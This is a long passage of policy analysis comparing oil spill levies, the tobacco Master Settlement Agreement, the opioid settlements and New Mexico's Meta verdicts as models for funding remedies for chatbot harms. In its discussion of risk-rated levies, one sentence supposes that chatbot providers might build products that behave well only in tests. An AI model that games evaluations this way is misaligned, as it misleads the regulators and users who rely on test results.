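| If the polluter is insolvent | The fund can still pay | The government may collect nothing |
| Reward for preventing a spill | Almost none | Up to $4,300 a barrel |

American refineries process roughly 6 billion barrels of crude oil a year, so a 9-cent tax per barrel raises about $540 million whether or not there is a spill. Penalties cannot provide such steady income or protect against an insolvent polluter. The tax also lets the government help victims without waiting for a trial. The oil spill fund can pay a business for lost profits when the polluter does not.

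The tax does little to make companies safer because careful and careless ones pay the same rate. A legislature could restore some of the link to fault by charging riskier companies more, as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation does with banks. For a chatbot levy, the state would need a trustworthy measure of risk, such as independent tests of how each product responds to a suicidal user. Providers would then have a reason to improve their results, but also to design products that behave well only in tests.

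A levy provides steady income only while legislators keep renewing it. The industry that pays it has a strong interest in letting it lapse, and the people who would benefit from the fund often do not yet know they will need it. The oil spill tax lapsed from the end of 1994 until 2006, and again in 2019. In 2020 Congress extended it only to the end of 2025. The Clean Water Act's penalties, by contrast, have no expiry date.

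Levies and penalties work best together when levies fund services and penalties deter violations. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Coast Guard billed BP and the other companies jointly for the government's response, and BP paid promptly. If all of them had been insolvent, the trust fund would have had to pay, up to a legal limit for each spill. A state could similarly fund its crisis line through a small charge on all chatbot providers, and keep penalties high enough that no provider gains by breaking the law.

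## What did the states do with the tobacco settlement money?

The tobacco settlement, the largest payment by an industry to the American states, came from lawsuits but works much like the levies on oil. During the 1990s, states sued tobacco companies to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers, mostly through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers: Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled separately.

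The companies must pay the states every year, with no end date. GAO's *Tobacco Settlement* (2005) put the first 25 years of payments at about $206 billion. Much of that money would arrive decades later, and *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement* (Cutler, Gruber and colleagues, 2000) estimated the present value of the main payments through 2025 at about $87 billion.

The companies also accepted limits on marketing, including bans on billboards, cartoon characters and clothing with brand logos. According to GAO, the agreement lets states use the money for any purpose, so each state's legislature decides how to spend it. The lawyers who negotiated the opioid settlements two decades later treated the lack of restrictions as a mistake to avoid.

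### A charge on every pack

The text on the company's website, R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024), sets out how to calculate each year's payment. Leaving out some smaller adjustments, the formula is

*Payment = B × I × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − V/V₀)]*

*B* is a base amount, which rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2018. *I* is an inflation index that grows each year by 3% or by the rise in consumer prices, whichever is higher. *V* is the number of cigarettes the four companies shipped in the previous year, and *V₀* is fixed at 475.656 billion. If shipments fall by 10%, the payment falls by 9.8%.

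The table applies the formula to the $9 billion base, before inflation.

| Shipments compared with *V₀* | Packs | Payment | Payment per pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.8 billion | $9.0 billion | 38 cents |
| 75% | 17.8 billion | $6.8 billion | 38 cents |
| 50% | 11.9 billion | $4.6 billion | 39 cents |
| 25% | 5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | 40 cents |

The total falls by almost three-quarters while the payment per pack hardly changes. The companies divide the total by market share, so a company that sells one more pack owes about 38 cents more. A cigarette tax works the same way. If the inflation adjustment had been the 3% minimum every year, the payment would have reached 84 cents a pack by 2026.

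In *The Tobacco Deal*, Bulow and Klemperer (1998) described the agreement as a national cigarette tax that its drafters called damages. By their account, only $2.4 billion of the payments was a true lump sum. The companies split that sum in proportion to their stock market value, so Philip Morris paid 68% of it, though the company sold only about 49% of the country's cigarettes.

The companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack immediately after signing. Cutler and colleagues put the combined upfront and annual payments at 32 cents a pack in 2000, so the increase covered them and left money for the four earlier state deals. Smokers therefore paid most of the cost. Bulow and Klemperer estimated that a similar deal proposed in 1997, which Congress never enacted, would have raised about $13 billion a year for governments and cost the companies about $1 billion a year in lost profit. A loss that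 small is a weak punishment for past conduct, although the higher price did discourage smoking.

The marketing limits also cost shareholders little, according to Bulow and Klemperer, because companies spent so much competing for new young smokers that they made very little profit from them. In the 1997 talks, the companies gave up the Joe Camel cartoon and the Marlboro Man after the first day.

Smokers in every state pay the charge, but each state receives a fixed share that the negotiators set in 1998. In an article that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) summarised, Bulow argued that smokers in Georgia, Kentucky, North Carolina and Virginia were paying over $100 million a year more than their states received. Bulow found no link between a state's share and its Medicaid costs, but *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* finds that the shares are strongly related to the medical costs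 of smoking, and also to political factors.

### Rivals outside the deal

A charge on only four companies gives their competitors a price advantage. Bulow and Klemperer estimated the advantage at about 40 cents on a pack that cost 20 cents to make, counting the four earlier state settlements. New companies could have taken much of the market, and the payments to the states would have shrunk as the four companies' sales fell.

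The agreement therefore makes the states responsible for limiting this competition. If the companies that signed lose more than two percentage points of market share compared with 1997, and economic consultants find that the deal was a significant cause, the payment falls by 3% for each further point, though the rate changes after a very large loss. For example, a seven-point drop would cut an $8 billion payment by 15%, or $1.2 billion, because the first two points don't count.

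A state can avoid the cut by passing and diligently enforcing a law against the price advantage. Its part of the cut passes to the states that did not. If a state with a 2% share were the only one without such a law, it could lose its whole payment of $160 million. Every state therefore had good reason to pass the law, which the states and the companies had drafted together.

Under the model law, a company outside the deal must either join or pay the same amount into an escrow account, according to a Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids fact sheet. A third party holds the money in case the state later wins a lawsuit against the company, and the company gets back whatever remains after 25 years. Bulow and Klemperer calculated that a 35-cent deposit would force the company to raise its price by about 55 cents, because it could not deduct the deposits from its taxable profit. This would put it at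 a 20-cent disadvantage against the companies that had signed.

As a reward for joining the settlement, small companies owe nothing until their market share passes its 1998 level or 125% of its 1997 level, whichever is greater. Liggett, the fifth-largest company, could sell about 400 million packs a year without owing anything. Philip Morris also agreed to pay Liggett $150 million to sign, and another $150 million for three brands that were probably worth half as much.

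These rules gave attorneys general a reason to defend the market share of companies they had just sued. In 2003, Vermont's attorney general urged colleagues in other states to reduce small manufacturers' sales, according to *Misspending, Abuses Marks Tobacco Settlement Anniversary*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a critic of the deal. The protection did not raise the largest companies' share. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* found no evident change in industry concentration, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* reported that the four companies' share had been falling steadily.

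### Where the money went

Between 2000 and 2005, states put $16.8 billion (30%) of the money into health care, including Medicaid, hospitals and research, according to GAO's *Tobacco Settlement*. They used $12.8 billion (almost 23%) to cover budget shortfalls. The shares changed sharply from year to year.

| Financial year | Budget shortfalls | Health | Payments on bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 36% | 24% | 2% |
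| 2004 (states' forecast) | 54% | 17% | 7% |
| 2005 (states' forecast) | 11% | 32% | 23% |

States were short of tax revenue after the 2001 recession, and they could move the settlement money to other uses without breaking any rule. In one year, the part they expected to spend on health fell by almost a third.

Health care spending repays the cost of past smoking, which the states had sued over. Very little of the money has gone to preventing new harm. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends how much each state should spend on discouraging tobacco use and helping smokers quit, and its recommendations for the 2026 financial year total $3.3 billion. The states will spend $728.6 million, or 22% of that, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. Only Maine meets its recommended level, and 17 states spend less than a tenth of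 theirs.

The campaign expresses this spending as 3.4% of the $21.7 billion that states collect from tobacco, but two-thirds of that revenue comes from ordinary tobacco taxes.

The settlement payments are $7 billion, according to the campaign's chart, so prevention spending equals about 10% of them. The payments alone could fund prevention at twice the level the CDC recommends.

The states deserve some credit for spending more on tobacco control when no law required it. Singhal (2008), in *Special interest groups and the allocation of public funds*, found that the median state raised this spending from nothing to $2.30 per resident. Singhal estimates that states put roughly 20 cents of each extra settlement dollar into tobacco control and almost nothing from an extra dollar of other income. The two figures would match if states treated all income alike.

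Singhal's explanation is that governments reward interest groups that can bring them new revenue. Health groups had helped make the case against the tobacco companies, and a politician who gave them nothing could expect less help with the next windfall. Suicide prevention groups might similarly get part of a chatbot penalty that no legislature had earmarked. But 20 cents is well below the 50 to 70 cents that Evans and Zhang found for lottery money earmarked for schools, and current spending suggests that the health groups' influence has faded.

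### Selling the future payments

Many states and counties raised money immediately by selling bonds that they would repay from their yearly settlement payments. A county that expected $10 million a year for 30 years could raise about $138 million if investors wanted a 6% return. If it spent that on a courthouse, it would have no settlement money left to help smokers quit until it had repaid the bonds.

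The largest sale was in Ohio, where a state agency sold $5.53 billion of bonds in 2007, backed by every payment the state was due, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Tobacco Payments Dip as Smokers Quit*. New York City sold its payments to a corporation it had created to issue such bonds, and used the proceeds for its building programme because it was nearing the legal limit on its own debt (NYC Comptroller's *Up in Smoke*). Other governments used bond money for roads, schools and social services. Niagara County, in New York, spent $700,000 on sprinklers for a public golf course.

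The bonds also moved the risk of falling settlement payments from governments to investors. Payments to the states fell to $5.8 billion in 2024, the lowest since they began, according to Bloomberg's *Riskiest Tobacco Bonds Slide as a Drop in Smoking Hits Payments* (2024). If cigarette shipments had stayed at their 1997 level, the formula would have produced at least $18.8 billion that year, before deductions such as the one for the four states with their own settlements.

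In June 2026, bonds from Nassau County, New York, became the first to default in the $80 billion tobacco bond market (The Star's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026)). The county's bond corporation had received $14.7 million and owed $44.2 million in principal and interest, according to Tobacco Reporter. Investors may still be repaid, though late, because the tobacco payments never end. New York City's bond corporation restructured its debt in 2006 and 2017, but neither restructuring removed the projected default (Bond Case Briefs' *Up in Smoke* (2025)).

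Governments that sold their future settlement payments early did well financially, because people smoked less than investors had expected. Selling can make sense when income is uncertain, but it is a poor way to fund a service that people will need every year.

### The states' stake in cigarette sales

Legislators knew from the start that the payments depended on smoking. At a hearing of the North Dakota Legislature (1999), Representative Belter asked whether the money would stop if virtually everyone quit. Heidi Heitkamp, then the state's attorney general, confirmed that it would.

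The payment formula gives a state little reason to keep its own residents smoking, because it counts shipments across the whole country. Suppose a state with a 2% share persuades its residents to buy 10 million fewer packs. At 84 cents a pack, the payments to all the states fall by about $8.2 million, but that state loses only about $165,000. If its own cigarette tax is $2 a pack, it also loses $20 million in tax. Tobacco taxes give a state a far larger stake in local sales, yet states have raised them from an average of 32 cents a pack in 1997 to about $2 now.

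The states have a much stronger interest in keeping the companies solvent. In 1999 a Florida jury found the tobacco companies liable in *Engle*, a class action for sick smokers in the state, and a ruinous award looked likely. A company that loses a trial normally has to post a bond for the full award to avoid paying while it appeals. In 2000, before the jury set punitive damages, Florida's legislature limited such bonds to $100 million. The jury then awarded $145 billion, which no company could have covered. Several tobacco-growing states, including North Carolina and Virginia, passed their own limits that year, and many other states followed.

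In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers of "light" cigarettes and set a $12 billion bond for an appeal. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next settlement payment to the states. More than thirty attorneys general, most of whose states had once sued Philip Morris, asked the court to accept a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it.

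The attorneys general had a reasonable argument for a smaller bond, since a bankrupt company might pay neither the states nor the smokers, and a smaller bond only postpones payment until the appeal is over. Higher courts also threw out both awards. But the bond protects the people who won at trial, and here the officials who might have supported them stood to lose settlement money for their states if the company went bankrupt. If a state's crisis line came to rely on yearly payments from one chatbot provider, its attorney general would face the same conflict whenever a family won a large verdict against that provider.

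### How much did the settlement reduce smoking?

Defenders of the agreement can point to the fall in smoking, from about 21% of American adults in 2005 to nearly 10% now. Most of the settlement's own effect on smoking came from higher cigarette prices, which did not depend on how states spent the money.

Cutler and colleagues started from research suggesting that a 10% rise in price reduces cigarette sales by about 4%. The 45-cent increase raised the price by about 20%, so they expected sales to fall by 8%. Sales fell by about 6.5% in 1999. After adding the effect of anti-smoking advertising and allowing for time, they predicted that sales would eventually fall by 11% to 13%. They assumed the marketing limits would have no effect, because companies could move their spending to other kinds of promotion.

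Cutler, Gruber and Hartman's *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement* (2002) valued the longer lives that would follow from the settlement in Massachusetts, the state for which they had detailed data, at $65 billion through 2025. An earlier version of the paper had valued the state's payments at $4 billion and its Medicaid savings at only $0.1 billion. The $65 billion estimate depends on the assumption that smokers had not already weighed the risk to their health against the pleasure of smoking. An economist who thinks they had would count much less of it as a benefit. The earlier version found that even a 60% cut in the estimated gain would leave about $24 billion.

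Smoking has since fallen by much more than 13%. Americans smoked 640 billion cigarettes in 1981 and 480 billion in 1997, according to Bulow and Klemperer, a decline of about 1.8% a year. If that trend had continued, they would have smoked about 305 billion in 2022, or about 270 billion after a further 12% reduction for the settlement. The largest manufacturers sold 173.5 billion that year, according to the FTC.

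The estimate is rough because the FTC's figure leaves out small manufacturers and the earlier trend included some tax increases. Still, it suggests that other causes reduced cigarette sales far more after 1998 than the settlement did. Federal tax rose from 24 cents a pack to $1.01, and state taxes rose too. Together, these increases have added about $2.45 a pack since 1997, almost three times the settlement's 84 cents. More than half of the states banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars, and many smokers switched to e-cigarettes.

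### The Truth campaign

Some of the money did not pass through a legislature. The agreement created a national foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, with $250 million over ten years for research and $1.45 billion over five years for public education. In 2000 the foundation launched "truth", a television advertising campaign to teach teenagers how tobacco companies had deceived the public.

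Matthew Farrelly and colleagues tested the campaign's effect in a 2005 study in the *American Journal of Public Health* by comparing changes in teenage smoking across parts of the country that had seen different amounts of its advertising. Smoking fell faster where teenagers had seen more of the advertisements. Among students aged about 13 to 18, it fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18% in 2002, and the researchers attributed about 22% of that fall to the campaign. That is 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. The advertising was not assigned at random, so other local differences could explain part of the result.

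The companies had negotiated two limits on this money. The first barred the foundation from "vilification" of tobacco companies, and Lorillard threatened to sue over the advertisements. The dispute lasted until 2006, when Delaware's highest court ruled for the foundation.

The second limit did more damage. From 2004 the companies had to pay $300 million a year for public education, but only if the manufacturers in the deal held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. By 1998 small manufacturers had an estimated 1.1%, so the condition was likely to fail unless almost all of them joined. It did fail, so the large payments stopped after 2003, and the foundation has since relied mainly on money it had saved and invested.

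## Did the opioid settlements tie the money to treatment and prevention?

The lawyers who settled the opioid cases had watched states spend tobacco settlement money on budget shortfalls, and they tried to prevent a repeat. Thousands of state, local and tribal governments had sued companies that made, distributed or sold prescription painkillers, arguing that they fuelled an epidemic of addiction. Overdoses have killed more than a million Americans since 2000.

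The settlements total $58.58 billion, according to the *Global Settlement Tracker* (2026). That figure includes $774 million from the supermarket chain Albertsons, whose agreement was not yet final in April 2026. The table lists the largest agreements.

| Company | Agreed | Maximum payment | Payment period |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (distributors) | 2021 | $21 billion | 18 years |
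| Johnson & Johnson | 2021 | $5 billion | Up to 9 years |
| Walgreens | 2022 | $5.52 billion | 15 years |
| CVS | 2022 | $4.9 billion | 10 years |
| Teva | 2022 | $3.34 billion, plus overdose medicine worth $1.2 billion | 13 years |
| Walmart | 2022 | $2.74 billion | Up to 6 years |
| Allergan | 2022 | $2.02 billion | 7 years |
| Purdue Pharma and its owners | 2025 | $7.4 billion | 15 years |

Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, took the longest to settle. Its owners, the Sackler family, withdrew about $11 billion from the company in the decade before it filed for bankruptcy in 2019, though part of that went to taxes. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected an earlier plan because it would have protected the family from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it. Under the new plan, the family pays up to $6.5 billion and Purdue pays $900 million. A bankruptcy judge approved it in November 2025,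 and it was due to take effect in spring 2026, when a new company, Knoa Pharma, would replace Purdue. State and local governments have a separate contract with the family that covers payments and enforcement, and Purdue is not a party to it (Purdue Pharma, *Govt Entity Direct Shareholder Settlement Agreement*, 2025).

Unlike the tobacco companies' payments, the distributors' payments do not depend on sales, so a state loses nothing when doctors prescribe fewer opioids.

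### What governments can buy

The distributors' agreement, attached to Wayne County Circuit Court's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal of Settling Distributors with Prejudice* (2022), requires governments to spend at least 85% of the maximum payments on "opioid remediation", meaning care, treatment and other programmes that address opioid misuse or reduce its effects. State of Hawaii's *National Settlements* (2024) gives the same 85% minimum for the 2022 agreements with Teva, Allergan and the pharmacies.

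The 85% applies to the full $21 billion, which includes $1.67 billion for lawyers. Governments therefore have to spend $17.85 billion on remediation. After the lawyers' fees, about $1.5 billion is left for anything else, roughly 8% of what governments can receive.

However, the definition of remediation includes repaying governments for what they have already spent on the epidemic. Suppose a state receives $100 million and had already spent more than that on addiction treatment. It could call part of the money reimbursement, put it in the general fund and build roads with it, and that part would still count towards the 85%. The agreement limits this by reserving at least 70% of the money for future remediation.

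Unless a state and its localities agree on another division, the money goes into three funds.

| Fund | Share | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Abatement accounts | 70% | Future remediation only |
| State | 15% | Remediation, reimbursement or, with a report, other uses |
| Cities and counties | 15% | The same as the state's share |

A state that keeps this division must also set up an advisory committee with at least as many local members as state members, and must spend at least half of the abatement money region by region.

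The *List of Opioid Remediation Uses* (2022), an appendix to the agreement, sets out what counts. Governments should give priority to nine core strategies:

- naloxone and other drugs that reverse an overdose
- treatment with medication, and other addiction treatment
- care for pregnant women and new mothers
- care for babies born with withdrawal symptoms
- help in moving from hospital into treatment and recovery
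- treatment in jails and prisons
- prevention
- syringe services
- research on which strategies work

A much longer, non-exhaustive list of approved uses follows. Prevention can include media campaigns, school programmes and community coalitions, and "media campaign" is broad enough that a county official could plausibly use it to cover a concert.

### Why local governments got a share

Cities and counties had filed most of the opioid lawsuits, and the companies did not want to pay the states and then face thousands of local trials. So the distributors made part of their payment depend on how many local governments gave up their claims.

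One bonus, worth up to $4.64 billion nationwide, depends on the localities that had already sued. A state gets 40% of its bonus if localities with 90% of the relevant population join, and the full amount if all of them do. A state could also qualify for a different, larger bonus by passing a law that blocked local lawsuits, and Michigan's legislature passed such a law in 2022. Local governments in many states could bargain for a large share of the money in return for signing.

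Local governments now control nearly half of the opioid settlement money nationally, according to Pattani's *Alarm raised over local control of opioid cash in Indiana and elsewhere* (2026). In Pennsylvania, 70% goes to counties, and Metro Philadelphia's *New website tracks how Pennsylvania's $2.2B in opioid settlement funds* lists the state among nine that gave localities majority control. The main advantage of local control is that state legislators can't move this money into the state budget, as many did with tobacco payments. But county commissioners and city councillors then decide how to spend it, and they often know little about addiction and have budget shortfalls of their own.

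### Who enforces the rules

The agreement's enforcement rules are weak. If a state spends less than 85% on remediation, the distributors can ask to reduce their payments to it, but only after talks with a committee of state and local representatives. The reduction cannot exceed 5% of the shortfall or come from money reserved for future remediation.

Suppose a state receives $1 billion over 18 years and spends $750 million on remediation, $100 million less than the 85% minimum. The distributors could reduce their payments by at most $5 million, so the state would gain at least $95 million by breaking the rule, even if the penalty were certain. The companies also have little reason to start a dispute over such a small sum with a government that regulates them.

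States and their larger localities can take each other to court over the abatement money, but people with an addiction and families of the dead can't, because the judgment gives no enforcement rights to outsiders. State attorneys general are the most obvious enforcers, but some argue that tracking the spending isn't their job, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Opioid settlement funds misused nationwide*. Only three states had a specific process for reporting misuse.

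When many bodies share settlement money, it can be unclear who is responsible for it, as in New York. HealthDay's *Agencies in New York and Beyond Pass the Buck* describes a "leadership vacuum" in which the federal government plays little or no role and each state divides control among several bodies. New York's lead agency for the settlements says it has no oversight of the 46% that goes directly to localities, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *How is $58B in opioid settlement money being spent*.

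The reporting rule is also weak. Governments have to report only the money they spend on something other than remediation. If officials decide that a purchase counts as remediation, they don't have to report it, so the rule depends on governments reporting their own misuse. New York's suicide prevention fund has a better rule, because the Office of Mental Health must report on every recipient.

Some states promised to publish more than the agreement required. According to the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Opioid Litigation Proceeds* (2025), by late 2024 only seven had kept those promises, and Alaska, Louisiana, Mississippi and the District of Columbia had published nothing about their spending decisions.

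### What the spending records show

Most of what the public knows comes from journalists and researchers. Every year, KFF Health News, the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health and the addiction charity Shatterproof search government websites, request public records and categorize each payment.

Governments received more than $6 billion in opioid settlement money in 2022 and 2023. They spent or committed about a third and set aside another third, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *New Database Catalogs More than 7,000 Ways Opioid Settlement Cash*. The researchers could not trace the rest. Governments spent or committed nearly $2.7 billion in 2024 and about $3.7 billion in 2025. The researchers changed their methods after the first year and warn against comparing the 2024 database with the earlier one.

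KFF Health News' *Sock Hops and Concerts* gives totals for some of the main uses in 2024.

| Use in 2024 | Amount | Share of recorded spending |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction treatment | $615 million | 23% |
| Overdose reversal drugs and training | $279 million | 10% |
| Prevention | $237 million | 9% |
| Housing for people with addictions | $227 million | 8% |

The categories can overlap because the researchers classified each payment in more than one way. Together, the categories cover at most half of the recorded spending. The rest includes recovery services, administration, police equipment, and grants to public bodies that did not explain how they would use the money.

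KFF Health News' *Opioid Settlement 2024 Expenditures Methodology* (2025) includes a payment if the researchers could find a sum and either a named recipient or a description of the work. The researchers often had to count promises as spending because many reports do not separate the two. If a state committed $1 million to recovery housing over three years without a yearly breakdown, they counted the whole sum in the first year. Actual spending in 2024 was therefore probably lower than $2.7 billion, at least for the payments they found.

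About 20% of the money in 2024 was untraceable. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers counted a state-controlled fund as entirely traceable if they found any record of spending from it.

Even so, the record is much better than the one for tobacco. States spend the equivalent of about 10% of their tobacco payments on preventing tobacco use and helping smokers quit, while addiction treatment alone received 23% of the recorded opioid spending in 2024. The list of approved uses probably helped, since an official who follows it will usually choose something useful. The high number of overdose deaths while governments were deciding and pressure from bereaved families may have helped too. The figures can't show how much governments would have spent on treatment anyway.

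### Doubtful purchases

Pattani lists several 2025 purchases only weakly linked to addiction. Camden, New Jersey, spent $150,000 on street lighting, and Carmel, Indiana, spent $130,000 on Flock surveillance cameras. Mullens, West Virginia, spent at least $84,000 on ordinary costs such as insurance, building utilities and vehicle repairs. Gilmer County, in the same state, spent $36,200 on a pickleball court.

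These four purchases total about $400,000, or 0.01% of the spending recorded that year. They show that the rules allow doubtful spending, but not how common it is. Nobody has gone through all 17,500 entries and published an estimate of the share that has no real connection to opioids.

Rules about who gets the money can cause larger problems than a few odd purchases. Louisiana gave sheriffs 20% of its settlement money, and Pattani, Zuraw and Botic (2026) found in *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash* that millions went on law enforcement gear and police technology. Sheriffs choosing between a treatment programme and new equipment will often choose the equipment, because their offices already know how to use it. Louisiana could have avoided much of this by giving the same money to health departments and letting sheriffs apply for grants to treat people in jail.

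The best-documented dispute is in Irvington, New Jersey, which spent more than $600,000 of its opioid settlement money on concerts in 2023 and 2024. Township officials said the concerts reduced stigma, and that staff at the events gave out overdose reversal medicine and helped at least four people seek treatment. If staff helped only four people seek treatment, the concerts cost more than $150,000 for each of them. In a report, New Jersey's acting comptroller, Kevin Walsh, called the spending a misuse of the money and asked the township to repay it. Irvington sued to stop Walsh from publishing the report, and lost.

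That case suggests that an independent auditor can fill a gap in the agreement's enforcement rules, since Walsh's office could investigate without waiting for a company or an attorney general to complain. The publicity may also have discouraged similar spending elsewhere, though nobody has measured its effect.

Other questionable spending seems well meant. Three Connecticut towns paid more than $30,000 in total for a former basketball player to tell students about his addiction. Linda Richter, who leads prevention research at the Partnership to End Addiction, told KFF Health News that one-off events are unlikely to have a lasting effect unless they are part of a larger programme. Many local officials said they had received little or no guidance on how to use the money.

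### When settlement money replaces ordinary funding

The agreement does not stop governments from using settlement money for services they already fund. Two footnotes in the *List of Opioid Remediation Uses* state that words such as "expand" and "provide" do not indicate "a preference for new or existing programs". A county could therefore pay its existing drug counsellors with settlement money and spend the saving on something else.

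The temptation to spend settlement money on other needs grew in 2025 and 2026, when the federal government reduced funding for addiction services and Congress approved large cuts to Medicaid, the biggest payer for addiction treatment. Nevada legislators considered using $5 million of opioid money for cash assistance to poor families. New Jersey's 2025 budget gave $45 million to hospital systems, over the state attorney general's objections. *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness* (Pattani, 2026) reports that New Brunswick, New Jersey, described $520,000 of spending on homeless services as "budgetary offsets and allocations" in its report to the state.

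In Washington, D.C., the 2027 budget led to a dispute over whether settlement money should pay for existing responsibilities, which would free tax revenue for other uses (Spears and Pattani, 2026, *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money*). Advocates questioned whether this use of the money was legal (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Faces Questions Over Whether Opioid Settlement Money Is Expanding Treatment*).

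Replacing other funding with settlement money is worse in some cases than in others. Suppose a clinic costs $1 million a year and loses a federal grant that covered all of it. If the state keeps the clinic open with settlement money, patients are better off than they would otherwise have been, although the clinic treats no more people than before. If the state was funding the clinic itself and replaces its own $1 million with settlement money, patients gain nothing. Both cases would look the same in a list of expenditures. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to know what the state would have spent without the settlement, which is hard to know when budgets are changing quickly.

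### Did the spending save lives?

Nobody knows how many lives the settlement money has saved. KFF Health News and its partners record where the money went, but do not assess how good the programmes are or whether they follow the evidence. The distributors' agreement requires governments to report some kinds of spending, but not how many people they treated or how many stayed in treatment. Research on effectiveness is one of the nine core strategies, but governments can choose how much to spend on it.

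Overdose deaths fell from about 110,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024 as the spending grew, but it would be wrong to credit the settlements with most of the drop. Deaths fell in most states at about the same time, including some that had spent little, and researchers have suggested other causes, such as a weaker supply of illegal fentanyl and wider use of naloxone.

Individual programmes would be easier to evaluate. Connecticut committed $58.6 million to a programme that gives people with a verified substance use disorder a rental voucher and a case manager. If more people apply than the programme can house, the state could choose among them by lottery and compare overdoses and time in treatment between applicants who got a place and those who did not.

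### What the payments cost the companies

The companies pay less than the headline figures suggest, partly because the federal tax rule on settlements lets them deduct restitution, though not penalties. The distributors' agreement describes all the money except lawyers' fees and similar costs as "compensatory restitution" and states that none of it is a fine or a penalty. If the tax authorities accept that description for the full $19.3 billion, the distributors will save about $4.1 billion in federal tax at the current 21% rate.

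In February 2021, the *Washington Post* reported that Johnson & Johnson and the three distributors each expected to recover around $1 billion through tax deductions. Cardinal Health planned to claim a $974 million refund under a pandemic relief law that let companies set recent losses against profits from earlier years, when the tax rate was higher.

The limits on spending help the companies argue that the money is restitution, and the states may have accepted that label in return for a larger total payment.

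Spreading payments over many years also reduces their cost. If the distributors paid $21 billion in 18 equal yearly instalments, the payments would be worth about $13.6 billion at the start, assuming 5% interest. The real figure is somewhat higher because the larger payments come earlier, according to the National Association of Counties' *Brief History of the $26 Billion Settlement*. Even before this discount, all the opioid settlements together come to less than 6% of the $1 trillion that the CDC estimated the epidemic cost in 2017 alone.

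Long payment periods also mean governments can lose money if a company goes bankrupt. Mallinckrodt, a maker of generic opioids, left its first bankruptcy in 2022 owing about $1.7 billion over eight years. It filed again in August 2023, and the second bankruptcy cut about $1 billion from that debt, so governments and victims received roughly $700 million.

The distributors are much stronger companies, but their agreement still leaves some of the risk with governments. Each distributor owes only its own part of the settlement, so McKesson would not have to cover a missed payment by Cardinal Health. After the first three years, a distributor whose credit rating falls far enough can postpone a whole year's payment. It must pay interest and cannot buy back its own stock until it has caught up. The buyback ban protects governments if a company would rather pay its shareholders, but not if the company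 doesn't have the money.

### What families received

The distributors' agreement has funds for states and localities but none for individuals. A mother whose son died of an overdose might benefit indirectly if her county opens a treatment centre, but she has no claim on the money. She could still sue a company herself, but she would have to prove that that company's conduct caused her son's death, which is hard if he took pills from several makers and later used heroin.

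The Purdue plan is the main exception. It sets aside about $865 million of the $7.4 billion, or nearly 12%, for individuals, including children born with opioid withdrawal. Lawyers expected a person who qualified to receive roughly $8,000 to $16,000, depending on how long the patient took the drug and how many others qualified. Surviving relatives can claim for someone who died.

Many families will get nothing even from this fund, because claimants have to show that a doctor prescribed a Purdue opioid. Pharmacies may have destroyed records from the 1990s, and someone whose addiction began with a friend's pills never had a prescription. A chatbot settlement could avoid this problem by requiring the provider to keep users' conversations until every claim is closed.

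## What do lawsuits, settlements and bankruptcy add?

The largest sums that states have won over online harm to young people come from general consumer protection laws, which are much older than the chatbot laws and forbid companies to mislead the public about any product. New Mexico's law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, a limit that has not changed in more than 50 years (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Yet in 2026 New Mexico's courts ordered Meta to pay almost $26 billion, most of it under that law.

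### New Mexico's two cases against Meta

In March 2026 a jury set $375 million in civil penalties against Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, that is 75,000 violations. In August a judge ordered a further $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

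The two sums have different purposes. The state constitution reserves penalties under the consumer law for school construction and other capital projects. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General* explains that the $567 million goes into an abatement fund because the court found that Meta had substantially contributed to a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as public health, and a court can make the wrongdoer pay to reduce it. About 60% of the $942 million is therefore for repairing harm, though no legislature had earmarked it for that. A state can get money this way only if it can prove a nuisance.

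The $942 million equals about six days of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. Investors seemed unconcerned, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

The other case, over privacy, produced a much larger penalty because of how the jury counted violations. It concerned Facebook's public statements about privacy and harmful content, including during the period when Cambridge Analytica obtained users' data. The state argued that each misleading statement had deceived everyone in New Mexico, not just Facebook users. The jury agreed, and on some counts it found 2.1 million violations, roughly one per resident (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026)). It found 43.9 million violations in total, equivalent to about 21 statements counted that way.

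| | Per violation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | $5,000 | $219.5 billion |
| State's request | About $800 to $910 | $35 billion to $40 billion |
| Judge's award | About $570 | $25 billion |
| Meta's proposed limit | About $79 | $3.45 billion |

In October Judge Francis Mathew found that the conduct justified the maximum, but cut the total by almost 89%. The award is still about 12% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The EU's AI Act would allow a fine of at most 7% of revenue, or about $14 billion, for a banned practice across the EU.

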